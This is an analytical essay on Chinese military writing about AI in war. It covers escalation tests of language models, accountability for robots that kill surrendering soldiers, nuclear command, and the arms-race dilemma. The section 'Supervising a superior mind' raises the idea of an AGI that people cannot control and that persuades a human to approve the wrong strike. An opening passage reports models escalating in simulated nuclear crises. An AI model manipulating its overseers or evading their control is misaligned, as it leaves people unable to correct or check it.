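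Tests of newer models have not settled the matter. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on crisis scenarios and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended much less escalation than Qwen2 72B or Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three later models play rival leaders in nuclear crises. The models showed little reluctance to use nuclear weapons, although all-out attacks were rare, and none ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which gives some support to Xu and Yang's worry about haste. But a model that can identify a scenario as a game may behave differently in command of real weapons.

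#### Supervising a superior mind

Rong and Hu doubt that people could keep control of an AGI. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he knows of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent. They also borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that computers don't need killer robots, because they can get people to pull the trigger. Keeping a human in the loop to approve every strike therefore doesn't protect against an AI that can persuade that person to approve the wrong one.

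Rong and Hu still answer that AI must remain under human control and that people must "align" it to human values, partly because people might misuse AI in moments of passion or impulse. As the translator remarks, that is an odd argument for giving people control. More importantly, if nobody can supervise an AGI, the need for human control is a reason not to put one in charge of weapons. Rong and Hu don't draw that conclusion, and instead recommend embracing AGI boldly while remaining cautious, studying it and strengthening oversight.

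The PLA Daily article says that war will remain war even if only machines fight, because its purpose is still to force an enemy to submit. It also says AGI could reanalyse military theory with some originality but could never grasp the practice of war. According to the translator, there was no visible follow-up in PLA writing over the next year or so.

### Robots that kill

In July 2025, Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang wrote in PLA Daily about humanoid robots, which they call the most humanlike weapons so far. Dang quotes their warning in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters* that large-scale use could lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", and inevitably to legal charges and moral condemnation. They want the military to carry out "ethical and legal research" on these robots.

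The PLA Daily article starts from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It argues that military humanoids plainly violate this law. According to Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots* (2025), the article proposes revising Asimov's laws so that robots obey, respect and protect people. It also says robots should be able to limit their use of force, stop an attack when necessary and comply with the laws of war. Engineers could test these last three as design requirements. The revised laws are less helpful, since a robot ordered to shoot someone cannot both obey the order and protect that person.

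It is also unclear why a human shape should matter, since a robot does not need one to kill indiscriminately. The Star's *Dogs of war* (2025) reports that state television has shown four-legged "wolves" with guns that approach an enemy stealthily and fire precise shots. However, Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023) argue in *Military robots should not look like a humans* that the shape itself may put more human lives at risk, which undermines the main reason for sending robots to war. For instance, troops who expect humanoids might fire at any distant figure, assuming it is a machine.

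PLA Daily has also published praise of humanoid robots. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into 'intelligent warfare'* quotes a commentary on their "tactical flexibility and strategic deterrence". Two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2026, PLA Daily urged researchers to move the technology faster from laboratories to military training grounds, according to a Reuters investigation by Baptista, who found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational PLA unit. Yuan Yi and his co-authors themselves describe the robots as slow, expensive and poor at adapting to their surroundings.

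#### A soldier who surrenders

Baptista also describes an August 2025 study from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The researchers modelled six combat robots, in two assault teams, helping troops clear a building room by room. They expected the equipment to be available within five to ten years. They did not specify the robots' weapons or rules of engagement, or how the robots would deal with civilians.

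Suppose an enemy soldier in such a building is shooting from a doorway. An operator sees him through a robot's camera, confirms that he is an enemy and authorizes the robot to fire. The soldier ducks behind a wall. Twenty seconds later he steps out with his hands half raised and his rifle on the floor. The robot identifies him as the authorized target and kills him.

The laws of war forbid attacks on people who are surrendering. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may not recognize surrender reliably, because recognizing it can depend on context, conduct and intent. A July 2025 article in PLA Daily, which Baptista cites, discusses letting robots fire at a living target that a person has verified. That verification would not protect someone who surrenders after the operator has correctly identified him as an enemy.

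If a human soldier had fired, a court could ask what he saw and convict him of a war crime, but it cannot try the robot. The operator approved a lawful shot and is to blame only if the camera showed the surrender in time to stop the robot. The commander is to blame if he knew that the robots could not recognize surrender and still sent them in with permissions that never expired. But if testers had assured him that the robots could recognize it, much of the blame shifts to the testers or to whoever accepted their results. The state must answer for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, but that does not punish any individual. Some authors in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample had this difficulty in mind when they wrote that too many people take part in making and using such a weapon.

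International courts have faced a similar question about states that support armed groups, and Li Qiang suggests in the Tsinghua CISS glossary that the courts' tests could apply to AI by analogy. A state has "overall control" of a group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organize, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires a direct order for the particular act. The army clearly had overall control of the robot. Effective control is doubtful, because the operator ordered the robot to shoot the man but gave no order to shoot him after he surrendered.

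Under a rule based on overall control, someone would always be responsible, though sometimes it would be an officer who could not have prevented the death. A rule based on effective control would be fairer to officers but might leave nobody to blame. An army could make the choice between them easier by having each permission to fire expire within seconds, or as soon as the target is out of sight, and by naming before the mission the officer responsible for the robot's ability to recognize surrender. The research that Yuan Yi and his co-authors call for could start with these measures.

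### Nuclear weapons

When Chinese President Xi Jinping met US President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for care in developing military AI. For nuclear weapons, their statement settles Rong and Hu's question about firing authority in favour of people, and it is far more authoritative than any theory article. But it is a political statement that does not define human control or give either side a way to check that the other is complying.

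It also covers only the final decision to launch. Yuan writes that Chinese analysts follow how other nuclear powers use AI in early warning, reconnaissance and command. They worry that missing or biased data will produce false assessments, that hackers will manipulate the systems, and that neither side can predict how the other's black-box systems will behave. A president who alone can order a launch may still have only minutes to decide, based on a warning from an AI system.

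The statement does not cover conventional weapons, even where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communications platforms. Yuan identifies this sharing as a further danger. An autonomous drone sent to destroy enemy communications could hit a relay station that also carries nuclear orders. A person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would have fewer working links to the forces and no easy way to find out whether anyone had intended the attack.

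## Caution and the pressure to compete

In a May 2020 PLA Daily article, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei explain why armies may field AI they know is unreliable. They write that the technology is still immature, which makes it hard to guarantee that a system will be robust or predictable. But AI helps a state gain a strategic advantage, and no great power is willing to risk falling behind its rivals. They call this a "prisoner's dilemma", which in game theory is a situation where each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

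### The prisoner's dilemma

Xu and Yang give no numbers, but an invented example shows what their claim requires. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to deploy immature AI weapons or hold back. A state gains 5 if it alone has the weapons and loses 5 if only its rival has them. If both have them, the advantages cancel out. Any state that deploys also loses 2 from accidents. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

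| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| A deploys | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gains 3 by deploying and nothing by holding back. If B deploys, A loses 2 by deploying too and 5 by holding back. So A does better by deploying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore deploy and lose 2 each, though neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

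Xu and Yang's dilemma arises only if the advantage of deploying AI outweighs the harm from accidents. If the advantage is worth only 1, a state that deploys alone ends up at −1, and holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. Xu and Yang assert without evidence that the advantage is large enough, and other PLA Daily authors give reasons to doubt it. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms"), published in PLA Daily on 1 October 2026, argues that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat capability. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command as well as technology. An army that deploys AI first may therefore suffer accidents immediately but wait years for the advantage.

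The lead also matters less if the rival has already developed and tested the same weapon and can field it within weeks. A state can therefore protect itself by preparing a weapon without deploying it, but from outside, this preparation looks much like racing.

Even if the advantage is large, two states could agree to hold back if each could check on the other. Checking is difficult because, as Xu and Yang remark, software is hard to track. A drone boat that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight. Restraint is easier where each state has its own reasons for it. China and the United States can each see, without inspecting the other, that letting a machine launch nuclear weapons could be disastrous for the state that does it. That may be why Xi and Biden could affirm human control over nuclear launches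 without any means of verification.

States also face this choice repeatedly, which can make restraint rational. Suppose that each state holds back until it sees the other deploy, and then deploys for good. A state that cheats gains 3 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one. If it weights each round by *δ* relative to the round before, holding back is at least as good when 3 ≤ 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), or *δ* ≥ 0.6. But if the cheating stays hidden for five rounds, *δ* has to be at least about 0.9, so poor verification makes restraint rational only for very patient governments.

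Repetition doesn't help if the first lead is permanent, because the loser never gets a chance to respond. Zhang Xicheng comes close to claiming that such a lead is permanent in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the track of intelligentization"), a PLA Daily commentary of 25 November 2026. He writes that whoever secures a place in the new fields can define the future, and that an army that is slightly slow will find it hard to overtake later. Yet the Chinese researchers whom Takagi cites expect AI to let the PLA overtake the American military, which led in the previous stage of warfare. If latecomers can overtake a leader once, a lead in AI need not be permanent either.

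Xu and Yang's title refers to managing the risks of intelligentization, but they list five risks, ending with terrorism, and propose no remedy. The example suggests why a remedy is hard to find. A state can reduce its own accidents through testing, without trusting anyone else. If testing cuts accident losses from 2 to 1, a race does half as much damage, but a state that deploys alone gains 4 instead of 3, so deploying becomes more tempting.

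### The case for pressing on

Writers who want to press on with military AI rarely deny its dangers. Many start from a maxim that Wu Yongliang, a military researcher, gave in full in PLA Daily (2019): first-class armies design war, second-class armies cope with it, and third-class armies trail along behind. The army that decides how the next war works thus makes everyone else fight on its terms. Takagi found this idea behind many of the 2023 articles that foresee new forms of warfare.

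The maxim doesn't necessarily favour AI. Liu Weiqi's article, which ran on the same PLA Daily page as Xu and Yang's warnings, opens with it and cites the Korean War as one example of good design. Chinese troops there were far worse equipped than the Americans, and they relied on night attacks, close combat and tunnels. An army can evidently design a war around its enemy's technology without matching it.

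A second argument is that it is a mistake to judge AI by its present flaws, because they may not last. Some of the writers Takagi read concede that current AI is only a set of parameters in a neural network, with no grasp of the reasons behind its conclusions. But they argue that with enough data and a large enough network, a change in quantity may become a change in quality, and they take ChatGPT as evidence that this has begun. Their forecast about ability has held up well, since models have improved enormously since 2023. It is less reassuring about safety, because a larger model can still learn from poisoned data, and an enemy has more reason to poison a model on which an army relies heavily.

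Others expect AI to outperform commanders. They point out that it had already outscored 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 percent in a biology olympiad, and conclude that it has a good chance of surpassing most officers. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, without studying any human games. Similarly, AI could learn to fight without human experience of war, which would suit an army with little recent combat experience.

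The analogy is weak because in Go the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and the program can always tell who has won. An AI can only practise war in a simulation, where it learns to exploit whatever rules the programmers wrote. Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang made a related objection in PLA Daily in 2020, writing that war is so random that even a simulation without serious errors, or the average of many runs, may be far from what happens. They would use simulations to understand a problem but not to predict results.

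If the analogy held, it would threaten the commander's final authority. Some of the same 2023 authors foresee a time when only AI can defeat AI. An army that still waited for an officer's decision would then be choosing to hold back in the prisoner's dilemma, and would be worse off whenever its enemy did not wait.

A 2023 article uses a story about London to suggest that the present difficulties are temporary. Its author says that 300,000 horses pulled the city's traffic in the early twentieth century and left heaps of manure along the streets. Nobody solved the problem, but it disappeared when cars replaced horses. The author suggests that many problems of conventional war may likewise lose their meaning once AI changes how armies fight. That may be true, but other PLA Daily authors describe dangers that come with AI, much like the road accidents and exhaust fumes that came with the car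 and that people had to deal with for a century.

Zhang's commentary of November 2026 makes the case most bluntly. He compares preparing for intelligentized war to an exam question that the PLA must answer before its rivals do. He writes that failing to respond is the greatest risk and that the PLA has no choice but to strive to be first. He criticizes commanders who use intelligent equipment with the habits of mechanized war, and says that advanced machines are only "technological ornaments" without shared data and trained people, but he names no danger in AI itself. He wants units to test AI in realistic combat training to make the PLA stronger, which could also expose dangerous faults.

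The October 2026 article on the trend of military intelligentization also opens with an appeal to necessity, Engels's remark that new technology changes warfare almost by force. But the remark, as PLA Daily quotes it, is about technical advances that armies can use and have already used. It explains why commanders cannot keep their old tactics once a weapon is in service, but it doesn't show that an army must adopt every weapon it could build.

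Rong and Hu advise embracing AGI boldly while staying cautious, but their advice includes no rule for cases where the two conflict, such as when a weapon could be used in war before testing is finished. Xi's call in July 2026 for wider military use of unmanned systems and AI favours boldness. The following month, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported on an article in China Military Science, the country's leading defence journal, by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wants algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. A second article in the journal was closer to PLA Daily's usual line and described algorithms that help commanders process information and plan.

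### Do the warnings restrain anything?

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, has done the largest study of PLA Daily's coverage of the subject. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control. He then searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as asserting the commander's final authority if it explicitly gave the last decision, or responsibility for it, to a person. The number of such articles more than tripled between 2018 and 2025, while the number mentioning AI or unmanned systems grew about 2.6-fold. The message has therefore become somewhat more prominent even as enthusiasm for AI has grown.

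Lim uses these counts to argue that the PLA's leaders are undermining what their newspaper promises, because the PLA is losing experienced commanders whom the newspaper calls irreplaceable. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim describes them as the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. When Lim wrote in August 2026, only Zhang Shengmin was left of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022. He is a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

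The purges matter a great deal to this argument if people should make the final decision because they judge better than machines. They matter little if the reason is responsibility, because a new and inexperienced general can answer for a decision as well as an experienced one. The purges also matter more for the high command than for a brigade choosing targets, which the vacancies in Beijing may not directly affect.

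Lim's second argument is that military software may rely on false data, because officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report what their leaders want to hear. Suppose a missile brigade has 60 working launchers but reports 90. Planning software that uses the report may assign the brigade a strike that needs 80, and a commander who approves the plan will see the same false figure. Lim expects the most damage in software that depends on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel. A system that tracks submarines from sensor data is much less vulnerable to false reporting.

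The term for fabricated data appeared in PLA Daily six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, and well over a hundred of the paper's articles discuss AI alongside data integrity. But Lim found none that connects the data military AI would use with the pressure to misreport that a purge creates. He tried several sets of search terms and got only articles on civilian statistics, enemy manipulation or technical flaws.

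A keyword search could miss an author who made the connection indirectly, for example through a story about an ancient general. Still, its absence from so large a collection is striking. Lim allows that officers may see the problem but be unable to publish it, because doing so would blame Xi's own campaign. The leadership knows about false reports, since disciplinary rules that the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". Officers may also discuss the effect on AI in classified documents, so the silence is better evidence of a limit on public debate than of what the PLA is doing.

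#### What the PLA is buying

Procurement records give more direct evidence of what the PLA does. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul drew on thousands of PLA purchase requests in their Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). By Lim's account, they found that the PLA is building prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support, and is further along than most observers assume. They also suggest that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may want AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

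Lim sees a conflict between these purchases and the views of PLA Daily authors, who almost never support replacing commanders with machines. The purchases alone don't establish a conflict, because most of these authors recommend decision-support systems, software that processes information and proposes plans but does not order action. Whether such a system replaces the commander depends on how officers use it, which a purchase request can't show. The technical requirements might be more revealing. If they regularly include a way to override the system, a record of who approved each strike and tests against deception, the warnings have reached the people who write contracts. The warnings have probably had little effect if the requirements cover only speed and accuracy.

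#### Why RAND and Takagi disagree

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, took a less favourable view of the Chinese debate than Takagi did. *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles raised concerns about scarce data, weak algorithms, commanders who know little about AI, hidden backdoors and "information cocoons". But they contained little discussion of escalation or of AI acting outside human control, two of the dangers Takagi found in many articles from 2023.

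The difference in sources may explain much of this. Takagi read military theory articles in one newspaper, where authors can speculate about future war. Wang and colleagues drew mainly on 16 academic journals with ties to the PLA, and concentrated on logistics and the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. An engineer writing about passing data between drones has no reason to discuss how wars start. The categories also differ. A drone that malfunctions and attacks the wrong target fits Takagi's description of a weapon out of control, but a researcher looking for "uncontrolled AI agency" might not count it.

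The debate may also have changed. PLA writing on AI turned to more practical subjects after 2023, and during the period that Wang and colleagues studied, PLA Daily ran one or two articles a month on how AI can strengthen kill chains. Some of the authors served in operational units, including an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command. But in January 2025, in the middle of that period, PLA Daily also published Rong and Hu's article, which discusses both escalation and an AGI that people cannot control, so "little attention" cannot mean none. Neither study counted warnings, so they cannot show whether concern about escalation fell after 2023. Finding out would require applying the same search to PLA Daily's theory articles from both periods.

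### Concern, commitment or criticism

Some Chinese warnings are aimed at the United States. On 11 March 2026, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin condemned the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, in a statement published by Tencent News. He said that giving algorithms power over life and death could make the disaster in the film *The Terminator* come true, and he opposed using a lead in AI to seek absolute military dominance. He was answering a question prompted by reports about American operations in Venezuela and Iran, and he did not mention any Chinese weapons.

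A day earlier, the spokesperson for the military's delegation to the National People's Congress had presented the year's defence spending. He named intelligentization as a spending priority for the first time, alongside mechanization and informatization, Global Times reported. In April, a Chinese military commentary argued from the war in Iran that it was "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to embrace AI, according to the South China Morning Post summary that Loosley (2026) shared in *China’s military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a “turning point”*. Within about six weeks, Chinese officials and commentators had treated American use of AI in Iran both as a warning and as an example to follow.

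But criticism of the United States cannot explain most of PLA Daily's warnings. Sun and Li advise the PLA's own commanders, and Xu and Yang wrote about great powers in general. An article on skewed training data is also of little use to a foreign audience.

Lim reads the repeated promise of human command as an institutional commitment. That reading fits the formula about final authority well, since PLA Daily has printed it every year since 2018, through several generations of AI. But a commitment to a phrase is easy to keep while the phrase remains vague, because an officer who has five seconds to approve a target still formally makes the decision.

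Professional concern best explains the more technical warnings, which are about failures that could lose battles. It also fits Lim's finding that PLA Daily authors defend human command in operational language more than 20 times as often as in terms of party control. Lim cautions that the same language can protect the standing of the officer corps, and officers have an interest in arguing that they are irreplaceable. That interest doesn't make them wrong about poisoned data or flattering software, but it may help explain why so many of their remedies give the commander a larger role, and why Xu and Yang, who describe the race most clearly, don't ask the PLA to slow down.
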